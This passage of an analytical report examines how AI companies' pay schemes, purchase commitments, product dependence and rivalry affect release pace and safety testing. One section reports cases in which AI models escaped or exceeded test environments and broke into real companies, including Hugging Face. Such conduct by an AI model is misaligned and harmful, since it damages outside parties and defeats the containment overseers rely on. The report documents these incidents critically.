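The gamble adds nothing to the average share price, but it raises the executive's average award from 100 to 120. Comparing a company with its peers also protects its executives if the whole industry overspends, because their company will look no worse than the others.

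Microsoft's senior executives earn bonuses based on revenue, operating income and individual performance. In 2024, after hackers linked to China and Russia had broken into its email systems, the company made cybersecurity a third of the individual performance portion. Nadella asked the board to take the breaches into account, and the board halved his cash bonus to about $5 million. His total pay for the year still rose to $79 million, because most of it was in shares.

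None of these arrangements rewarded the safety of AI models directly. Executives paid in shares lose money from an AI accident only if investors think it will hurt profits. Boards revise their pay schemes every few years, and Microsoft's change is a precedent for adding AI safety, but the sums tied to safety would have to be much larger to compete with the share awards.

### Promises that outlast the forecast

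Even if a board decided to spend less, the company would already have promised much of the money. Alphabet's purchase commitments grew from $811 billion in June to $924 billion in September, more than five times the cash its operations brought in over the previous year. Leases that had not yet begun rose from $85 billion to $130.5 billion, according to Rijo.

Suppose a company agrees to buy $100 million of chips in two years' time, with a $70 million fee if it cancels, because it expects the chips to bring in $120 million. By the delivery date, demand has weakened and they will bring in only $50 million. The company still takes the chips, because it would lose $50 million by taking them and $70 million by cancelling. A shareholder who objects at that point is right that the purchase was a mistake, but cancelling it would lose the company $20 million more than going ahead.

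The actual penalties for backing out of commitments vary. A company could easily resell chips while they are scarce, but Alphabet would find it harder to get out of energy contracts that require it to pay whether or not it uses the electricity.

Alphabet has also guaranteed other companies' payments for data centres and power equipment, up to $98.5 billion. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can use the building itself or sublet it. The guarantees are a cheap way to secure capacity while demand is strong. But tenants are most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and Alphabet would then have spare data centres of its own. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the word "backstop" reminded him of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Alphabet does disclose its guarantees, but only as totals in a quarterly filing, after it has signed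 the contracts.

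## How does product dependence change the pace of releases?

In July 2026, Alphabet's investors were worried because the next Gemini Pro model was late, a more immediate problem than the company's guarantees, which may take years to cause trouble. A delay matters more to a company that has built AI into most of its products, because many of them depend on the same model. Such a company also has more to lose if it releases a bad model.

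After training a model, a company opens it to developers through an API, usually at about the same time as to paying subscribers. Most people use it later, when the company puts it, or a smaller model derived from it, into products with hundreds of millions or billions of users.

| Step | What hastens it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A rival's stronger model, more chips | Chip shortages, training runs that disappoint |
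| Release to developers | Rivals' releases, analysts' questions | Too little compute to serve customers, the risk of misuse by hackers |
| Release in large products | Product events, divisions waiting to launch features | Cost per answer, reliability, reputation, law |

Product events bunch launches together. At its yearly I/O conference in May 2025, Google said it would open AI Mode to all Americans and run it on a custom version of Gemini 2.5, according to Axios' *Google is putting more AI in more places* (2025). A year later, the company published a list titled *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). A fixed date can lead a company to rush an unfinished product or delay one that was ready earlier.

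Serving cost is often the main cause of delay in the last step. Pichai said that Google cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78 percent over 2025, which is about 12 percent a month at a steady rate. At that rate, a model that costs 2 cents per answer at launch would take five and a half months to reach 1 cent. If Google can't spend more than 1 cent per answer on a search page, it has to wait that long or use a smaller model.

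Legal objections can delay a release by months in one region without delaying it elsewhere. In June 2024 Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plan to train models on people's public posts. Meta released a limited version in Europe in March 2025.

### Ship now or wait a month

Suppose a company has a finished model and could spend another month testing it. The delay would cost $300 million in lost business and cut the chance of a costly failure from 5 percent to 3 percent. If a failure would cost $10 billion, that 2-point reduction saves $200 million on average, which is less than the delay costs, so the company should ship. The company should wait if a failure would cost $20 billion, because the average saving rises to $400 million.

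In general, let *D* be the cost of the delay, *L* the cost of a failure, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chance of failure without and with the delay. Waiting is worthwhile when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *D*.

With these figures, the month of testing breaks even if a failure would cost $15 billion. The result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the testing cut the risk only to 4 percent, a failure would have to cost more than $30 billion to justify the wait. Further months of testing usually reduce the risk by less. If a second month cut it from 3 percent to 2 percent, the company would save $200 million even in the $20 billion case, which is less than the delay would cost, so it should ship after the first month.

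Having more users raises the cost of both a delay and a failure. A company with a tenth of the users might lose $30 million from the delay and $1 billion from a failure. The extra month would save it $20 million, less than the delay would cost, so it should ship, just as the larger company should when a failure costs $10 billion. If both costs grow in proportion to the number of users, that number doesn't affect the decision.

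A larger company may lose disproportionately more from a failed release. A small developer whose new chatbot fails loses some of its chatbot users. If Google Search gives dangerous advice, people may also trust ordinary search results less, and advertisers may leave. If that damage to the older business raised the total loss from $10 billion to $20 billion, the larger company should wait.

The risk of fines can also make companies with large existing businesses slower to release AI products. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a fine can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be more than $24 billion, even for a violation involving a product that earns nothing.

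Product dependence can make delay more expensive. For example, if one model is late, a company might lose $150 million in search advertising, $100 million in cloud sales and $50 million in office subscriptions, for a total of $300 million. Each division has a reason to press for an early release, and none would bear all the consequences of a failure.

### Releasing to some people first

A company can release a model to some users first, rather than to everyone now or everyone later. Suppose paying subscribers are a tenth of its users but account for half of the $300 million that a month's delay would cost. If the company gives them the model now and everyone else a month later, it loses only $150 million from the delay. Suppose also that a month of real use finds the same faults as a month of testing. Any failure that month would reach a tenth of the users and cost a tenth as much as it would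 after a full release.

The table shows the expected total of delay and failure costs.

| Plan | If a full failure costs $10bn | If a full failure costs $20bn |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now | $500m | $1,000m |
| Everyone in a month | $600m | $900m |
| Subscribers now, everyone else in a month | $470m | $790m |

The staged release is cheapest in both cases, but it works less well for harms that don't depend on the number of users. One criminal with a subscription could use a model to break into a hospital's computers, so limiting the model to a tenth of users offers little protection. Google dealt with that risk separately by giving its two strongest Gemini 4 models first to trusted cybersecurity organisations through its Fairwind Program. It released both models to the public 13 days later.

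### When Gemini reached Search

Google has described its approach to Search in similar terms since 2025. "AI Mode is where we'll first bring Gemini's frontier capabilities," the company said that May, according to Thurrott's *AI Mode in Search, New Gemini Features* (2025). Google said it would move features into ordinary search once it had feedback. The table covers the main models that either have a clear date in Search or are clearly absent from it.

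| Gemini model | General release | Arrival in Search | Who received it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 20 May 2025, as a custom version | AI Mode users in the United States |
| 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | Paying subscribers in the United States, in AI Mode |
| 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Same day | AI Mode users generally |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Same day | AI Mode users generally |
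| 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 (partners from 30 September) | 13 October 2026 | Paying subscribers worldwide, in AI Mode |
| 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 (partners from 28 October) | By early December 2026 | Subscribers to Ultra, the most expensive plan, in AI Mode |
| 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | Same day | Everyone |
| 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Not listed for Search by early December | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro took eight weeks to reach Google Search after its launch. Gemini 3 Pro reached Search on launch day, which Google presented as a first for a Gemini model. 9to5Google's *Google brings full AI Mode prompt box to Chrome address bar* reports that 3 Flash had one of the company's fastest rollouts.

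However, only paying users got the strongest models quickly, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon*. Free users waited a month for Hydrogen, a faster model that Google adapted from Carbon. A year earlier, 3 Flash had similarly followed 3 Pro after 29 days.

Google has adopted new models more slowly in AI Overviews than in AI Mode. AI Overviews appear whether or not the user asked for AI, so they have the widest reach, and Google can least tolerate high costs or mistakes there. It switched them to Gemini 3 in late January 2026, about ten weeks after that family's launch. Google called Gemini 4 Hydrogen its biggest model upgrade to Search yet. Hydrogen became the default in AI Mode but still handles only the hardest questions in AI Overviews, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*.

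Most changes that users notice don't need a new model. Google made more than 250 product launches within AI Mode and AI Overviews in the last quarter of 2025, a period with two main model releases.

### The delay that analysts noticed

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and observers reportedly expected the next Pro model in June. It had not appeared by Alphabet's earnings call on 22 July (Alphabet, 2026). On the call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how confident Pichai was that Gemini could stay at the frontier, since Google seemed to release models less often than other leading laboratories. Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how Google could speed up.

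Pichai replied that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing and that Google had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4. Google also planned to release models "almost at a monthly cadence."

According to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, Alphabet's shares had fallen about 9 percent since late April because of the delays and the departure of senior staff. The businesses that use Gemini showed no sign of damage yet, with search and cloud revenue both growing quickly. The top model's delay of a few months seems to have worried investors well before it affected customers, although developers who had already chosen a rival for coding might not come back.

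The questions can't have led Google to develop Gemini 4, which was already in training, but they may have influenced how Google divided and announced its later releases. Google never made Gemini 3.5 Pro generally available. Its next large model was Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September as "rolling out soon", ten weeks after Pichai had told investors that pre-training was under way.

### Was the faster pace real?

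Google beat Pichai's target. In the 120 days after 21 July, it released Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and the four Gemini 4 models in the table, an average of one model every 20 days. On 2 December it added Gemini 4 Live, a voice model.

Press accounts differ on how quickly the four main Gemini 4 models came out. Faisal counts five weeks, from Argon's general release on 13 October to Neon on 18 November. 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, counts seven weeks because it starts with Argon's announcement on 30 September. Both counts are correct, which shows that a company can easily change its apparent pace by announcing a model before most people can use it.

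Giving each version its own name also makes new models seem more frequent than they are. Carbon builds on Argon, and Google adapted Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon. Before Argon, the last model Google described as new, rather than a modification of an earlier one, was Gemini 3 Pro, released eleven months earlier. Pichai had told investors to expect this pattern, with Gemini 4 as a baseline on which Google would "rapidly iterate". Google therefore releases versions of a model monthly but still takes most of a year to produce an entirely new one.

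Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in November that the pace was partly due to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build new models. AI systems help DeepMind's researchers design models, choose settings, generate training data and find bugs.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of Google's code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. Over roughly the same period, the gap between new Flash models shrank from nine weeks to three. But people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, so engineers' time could still be the main limit on the pace of releases.

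Three other factors could each have shortened the intervals between releases without AI contributing to research. Kavukcuoglu had taken over Gemini's development in August, before the run of releases. DeepMind also had more compute for Gemini 4, and adapting an existing model takes less work than training a new one. Google has published nothing that would separate the effects of these factors.

Developers seem to have responded well to Neon. After its release, customers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many companies' models, spent more on Google's models than on OpenAI's, according to 商傳媒. Customers can switch models easily there, so their spending probably shows the benefit of a new release sooner than search revenue would.

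Fast releases also create extra work for customers. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Argon launched at $2 per million input tokens, with a rise to $4 due after 30 November. Google seems to have retired it by early December. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes Google's guide to using Gemini 4, which lists only Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. A business that spent six weeks adapting its product to Argon would have had to start testing again almost at once. Google's own divisions face the same work, which limits how many new models they can usefully adopt.

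### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's experience shows how a weak release can delay the next one. On 5 April 2025, it published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and put Llama 4 into its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram the same day. A third, much larger model, Behemoth, was still in training.

Maverick initially ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and Meta never released it.

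Meta had reasons to hurry. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a strong open model in January, and Meta's first conference for Llama developers was due on 29 April. It is unclear whether either brought the launch forward. The weak models would probably have disappointed developers even if Meta had released them a month later, since testing can show that a model is poor without making it much better.

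After Llama 4, Meta replaced much of the team and reorganised its research. Its next new model, Muse Spark, came twelve months after Llama 4, and Muse Wonder followed six months later. A failure can therefore delay a company as well as lose it money. If hurrying saves one month but a failure would cause a six-month reorganisation, a company that cares only about speed should hurry only if that raises the chance of failure by less than about 17 percentage points.

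Meta released the Muse agent more cautiously than it had released Llama 4. It opened the agent in the United States in early September 2026 without waiting for its best model, Muse Wonder, which was ready a month later. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). That is only about a third of one percent of the more than three billion people who use Meta's apps every day.

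Muse is expensive to run, which is probably one reason its release started narrow. An agent may work on a task for an hour, using much more compute than a chatbot answer. Meta could put Llama 4 into every app at once partly because the model was cheap to run.

### Alexa+ and the cost of replacing something that works

Amazon took much longer to update Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers. It demonstrated a version that used a large language model in September 2023, announced the finished product, Alexa+, in February 2025, and began giving American customers access a few weeks later. Everyone in the United States could use it by February 2026. The process took 28 months, about as long as Apple needed for its new Siri.

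The old Alexa already set timers and turned off lights reliably. If it handled 99 percent of requests correctly and a household made ten a day, it would fail about once every ten days. A more capable assistant that got 97 percent right would fail about once every three days, and the household would think it was worse, even if it could also plan a holiday. Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head of AI research, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that hallucinations (false statements by a model) had to be "close to zero" before launch.

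Amazon also had reasons to wait before a release. Customers had already bought hundreds of millions of Alexa devices and were unlikely to discard them because a chatbot on their phone was more capable. Alexa earned little directly, so a month's delay cost Amazon little. Meanwhile, AWS could sell other companies' newest models to developers, who expect to test a model before relying on it.

### Are diversified companies slower?

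Google released fewer new flagship models than the two leading AI-only developers from February 2025 to early March 2026. The table covers general-purpose models that were each company's strongest, or close to it.

| Company | Models | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 74 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 69 days |
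| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 126 days |
| Meta | Llama 4 | No second release |

Much of Google's apparent slowness comes from naming. It released improved versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June 2025 without changing the version number, while OpenAI gave new numbers to changes of perhaps similar size. If those two versions count, Google's average time between releases falls to 76 days. This count slightly favors Google, because OpenAI also updated some models without renaming them.

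Google released major models less often than OpenAI later in 2026. It went almost eight months between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, though it released several Flash models in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March and had reached GPT-6.1 by November.

Release dates for developers don't show how long the public waits, so the next table compares products. If a smaller or adapted model reached free users first, the table counts its release to them as the arrival.

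| Model | First general release | Free chatbot users | Free users of Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | 30 days later | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 12 days later, as GPT-5.4 mini | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 4 days later | 56 days later, as a custom version |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | 29 days later, as 3 Flash |
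| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 30 days later, as Hydrogen | 30 days later, as Hydrogen |

Free users waited an average of 14 days for a new model in ChatGPT and 11 days in the Gemini app, which is not a meaningful difference with only three models each. Google Search users waited 38 days. Anthropic fits the chatbots' pattern of shorter waits, since it gave free users Claude Sonnet 4 on launch day in May 2025, though it kept the more expensive Opus 4 for subscribers.

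In this small sample, Google updates its chatbot about as quickly as OpenAI does, but it is slower to update the product that earns most of its money. The long delays at Amazon and Apple also involved established products that people relied on for everyday tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have no search engine or home assistant as old as these, so it is unknown whether they would have replaced one faster.

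ChatGPT is starting to resemble an established product. When GPT-5 replaced the older models in August 2025, so many people objected to losing GPT-4o that OpenAI restored it for subscribers within days. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, then promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

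## Does pressure to ship weaken safety testing?

A company that wants to release a model sooner can shorten its safety testing, and most customers would not notice. Before a release, its staff and outside specialists test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, and whether it might mislead or harm its users. They also deliberately try to make the model misbehave, which is called red-teaming. This work can take weeks, and fixing what the testers find takes longer.

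### A race that punishes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

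A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins with an AI that works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

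*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
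| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In these examples, a disaster is more likely with more teams and less likely with less enmity. A wide range of capability also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by being reckless. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows everyone's capability. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so *s* is its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, it takes a tenth of the possible precautions. AI companies today follow each other's benchmark results closely, which puts them nearer to the last column than the first.

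The model assumes a single race with one winner. Real companies release AI systems every few weeks, and the company in second place can still earn billions. The model also leaves out small failures, which are much more common than disasters and give a company a chance to learn.

A company's *e* depends partly on how much its business would suffer if a rival had a better model. Apple licenses Gemini, so it loses little when Google's models improve. Google would lose part of its search business if a rival's model were far better than its own. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing besides AI, so their *e* is probably higher still. Owning part of a rival lowers *e*, because the owner shares in the rival's success, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Google does with Anthropic. On this reasoning, diversified companies would take more precautions than AI-only developers.

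### When customers reward safety

Competition can also make products safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that for this to happen, the company has to know how safe its product is, and customers have to be able to find out and be willing to pay for a safer one. An unsafe product then loses sales and damages the company's reputation, and lawsuits and regulation add to the cost.

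AI meets these conditions poorly. Customers cannot judge a neural network any better than airline passengers can judge the software that flies their aircraft. Even the developer may be unable to predict where its model will fail. A failure may also harm people who are not customers, just as faulty brakes can injure a pedestrian.

A company that bears only part of the harm from a failure will test too little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious failure would do $40 billion of damage, the company would bear $10 billion of it, and each week of testing would cost the company $90 million in lost business.

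| Testing | Chance of failure afterwards | Expected saving to the company from that week | Expected saving to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | – |
| First week | 3% | $200m | $800m |
| Second week | 2% | $100m | $400m |
| Third week | 1.5% | $50m | $200m |
| Fourth week | 1.25% | $25m | $100m |

The company stops testing after two weeks because the third week would save it less than $90 million. For society as a whole, all four weeks are worth their cost. If courts made the company pay for all of the damage, it would test for all four weeks.

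However, courts cannot collect more than a company has. A developer with only $4 billion to lose would save $80 million from the first week of testing, so it would not test at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this limit among several reasons why AI developers may take too little care. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the subject, but the point about limited assets is standard in legal economics. It implies that companies with large reserves, such as Alphabet, have more reason to test. Trout also argues that companies of any size may do too little safety research because it is expensive and rivals can use the results without paying for them.

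Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, and each week of delay costs the company $150 million instead of $90 million. It will stop testing after the first week. Most of the extra $60 million is business that would go to the rival, so losing it hurts the company but hardly hurts society. The rival has the same reason to hurry, and each company's haste increases the other's. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They think drug companies mostly avoid such a race because regulators and courts have made unsafe medicines too expensive to sell.

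They also admit that their argument depends on an advantage to being first, and that latecomers often do better. The Gemini app, which started well behind ChatGPT, is one example.

### Bard and Bing

This pressure first became public on 6 February 2023, when Google announced its chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Google's advertisement showed Bard making a false statement about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing and that it was starting a programme with outside testers that week. It opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain six weeks later.

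That April, Bloomberg reported on the launch after speaking to 18 current and former Google employees and seeing internal documents. Some staff had asked the company not to release Bard, and one had called it "a pathological liar". According to the report, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, had overruled an assessment by members of her team that Bard was not ready. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had reported the risks to senior executives, who approved a limited, experimental launch with warnings to users.

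Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some of its early testers and told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Within ten days, Microsoft limited how many questions users could ask in a conversation. It said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that it had not fully expected people to use a search tool this way.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tried out an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with some Bing users in India in late 2022 without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

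The missed approval is a documented shortcut. Whether Gennai's decision was also a shortcut is disputed, since her superiors were entitled to accept the risk. The claim that competition caused either of them is an inference, though a good one. The New York Times also obtained an email in which Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later.

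Product dependence is an imperfect explanation for these events. Google had an enormous search business to defend, while Bing was small and Microsoft had little to lose in search. Yet Microsoft is the company that confirmed skipping a review. It was trying to take Google's customers, which can create as much pressure to release quickly as defending an existing business.

### A safety report that came three weeks late

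Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations. Google published the card on 16 April, 18 days after free users of the Gemini app got the model. Outside experts complained that the card was short and left out important results.

Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested and red-teamed the model beforehand, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a public promise. Google and other developers had voluntarily committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how they test their models. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers had examined its models, including Gemini 2.5.

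Google's delay in publishing is certain, but it does not show that Google cut the tests short, because a company can finish its tests and still be slow to write them up. Still, outsiders could not check Google's account when it mattered most, and calling a release experimental makes little difference to the risk once anyone can use it. OpenAI was no more open that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

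### Rules that allowed too much

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. The rules allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to give false medical information. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

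These rules are better evidence of a company lowering the standard its testers apply than of a company rushing, since nobody seems to have written them in a hurry. A tester who follows them carefully will pass a chatbot that most parents would consider dangerous.

Meta's dependence on attention may have contributed, because a livelier chatbot would keep people in its apps, where they see adverts. Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed people, that Mark Zuckerberg had complained to managers in a meeting that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. But other developers also want people to keep using their chatbots, and the two people's recollections cannot establish why a committee approved a sentence.

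### Tests that reached real companies

In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the protected systems of three real companies during security tests, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was running exercises in which models attacked the computer systems of a fictional business. Through human error, the business's name matched a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access that they should not have had.

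Google said that Gemini had mistaken the companies for part of the test and stopped once it determined that they were real. It also said that the incidents caused no damage, and that it had made sure the three companies knew about them and had worked with its testing partner to change the procedures. Meta had confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and promised a full account after an investigation.

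AI-only developers had the same trouble. Irregular said that one issue had affected Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it told all four in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). In a more serious incident, OpenAI's models escaped a secure test environment on their own and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

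None of this shows that anyone skipped a test to release a product sooner. A person familiar with Meta's case told CNN (2026) that tests have to become more complex as models become more capable, which leaves more room for mistakes. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been monitoring the models in real time. Such monitoring is fairly cheap, so its absence is a real weakness in the testing, but it is unknown whether haste caused it.

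The companies differed more in what they did afterwards. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular had told it about them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary. Google said it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing something its developer does not want. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its own models' behaviour was misalignment, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Both companies could be right if Gemini did stop when it recognised its mistake.

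Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that customers were giving security more weight in choosing AI suppliers after these events. This rewards safer suppliers, but it also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about incidents, since customers can only respond to those they hear about. In a letter to Meta, Blunt Rochester's Senate office (2026) asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure, which would mean companies could no longer choose whether to disclose incidents.

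### The same haste without other products

OpenAI's record suggests that AI-only developers do not take fewer shortcuts, which is evidence against product dependence being the main cause. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had only days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster.

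OpenAI announced GPT-4o one day before Google's I/O conference. A rival and a deadline are enough to create pressure to ship, even at a company like OpenAI that had no office software or search advertising to protect.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of companies' safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades into a score out of 4.3. The table shows four of the companies and three of the areas.

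| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |

The AI-only developers get higher grades overall. But the risk assessment grade, which covers testing, is the most relevant to whether companies test enough, and Google DeepMind gets the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic in that category. It gets lower grades mainly on who has the authority to stop a release and how staff can report concerns.

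The grading sheets do show one sign of haste at Google. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each released the same version of their model that had gone through final safety testing. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of tests, though it described the changes. It also took part of its published evidence on that model from its report on the previous one, Gemini 3 Pro. Both practices are easier to defend when the changes are small, but more tempting as releases speed up. If a full round of tests takes six weeks and a new version is ready every 20 days, testers always have at least two rounds under way.

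A company under heavy pressure to release a model can evidently still do more testing than before. Meta's grade rose while it was hurrying to catch up. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes tests for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and explains how the company decided to launch. Meta could not rule out that the model would be a high risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, but judged the risk moderate or lower with them.

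All four companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. The reviewers faulted all four frameworks for rarely setting numerical thresholds and for leaving the final decision to commercial leaders. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers, it is unclear who at Google could halt a release against the executives' wishes, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases.

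All four have also weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it. The race model would predict this weakening, which has happened at companies of both types.

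Outside testing before release is weak across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no independent checks of the companies' own results. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their outside testers, who may be reluctant to displease a client. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time. This delay matters because the break-in at Hugging Face began with an unreleased OpenAI model.

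Government testing is another check. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department evaluate their strongest models before release, according to Fortune (2026). The announcement later disappeared from the department's website. The AI-only developers OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar agreements under the Biden administration. The agreements give little indication of how thorough the tests are.

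### Why nine companies are too few

The result of the comparison depends on which companies it includes. Of the nine, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba's cloud division belong to diversified companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai are AI-only developers. xAI, which belongs to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, could count as either.

| Companies compared | Average score, diversified | Average score, AI-only |
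|---|---|---|
| The four in the table above | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| All nine, with xAI as AI-only | 1.40 | 1.21 |
| All nine, with xAI as diversified | 1.21 | 1.32 |

Moving one company from one column to the other changes which type of company looks safer. Even the clear lead in the first row could easily be luck, because the two AI-only developers would take the top two of the four places one time in six even if company type had no effect on safety practices.

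Scores also vary widely within each type. Google DeepMind scored 0.27 points below OpenAI but 0.69 above Meta. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic, and that history may explain its score better than its lack of a search business does.

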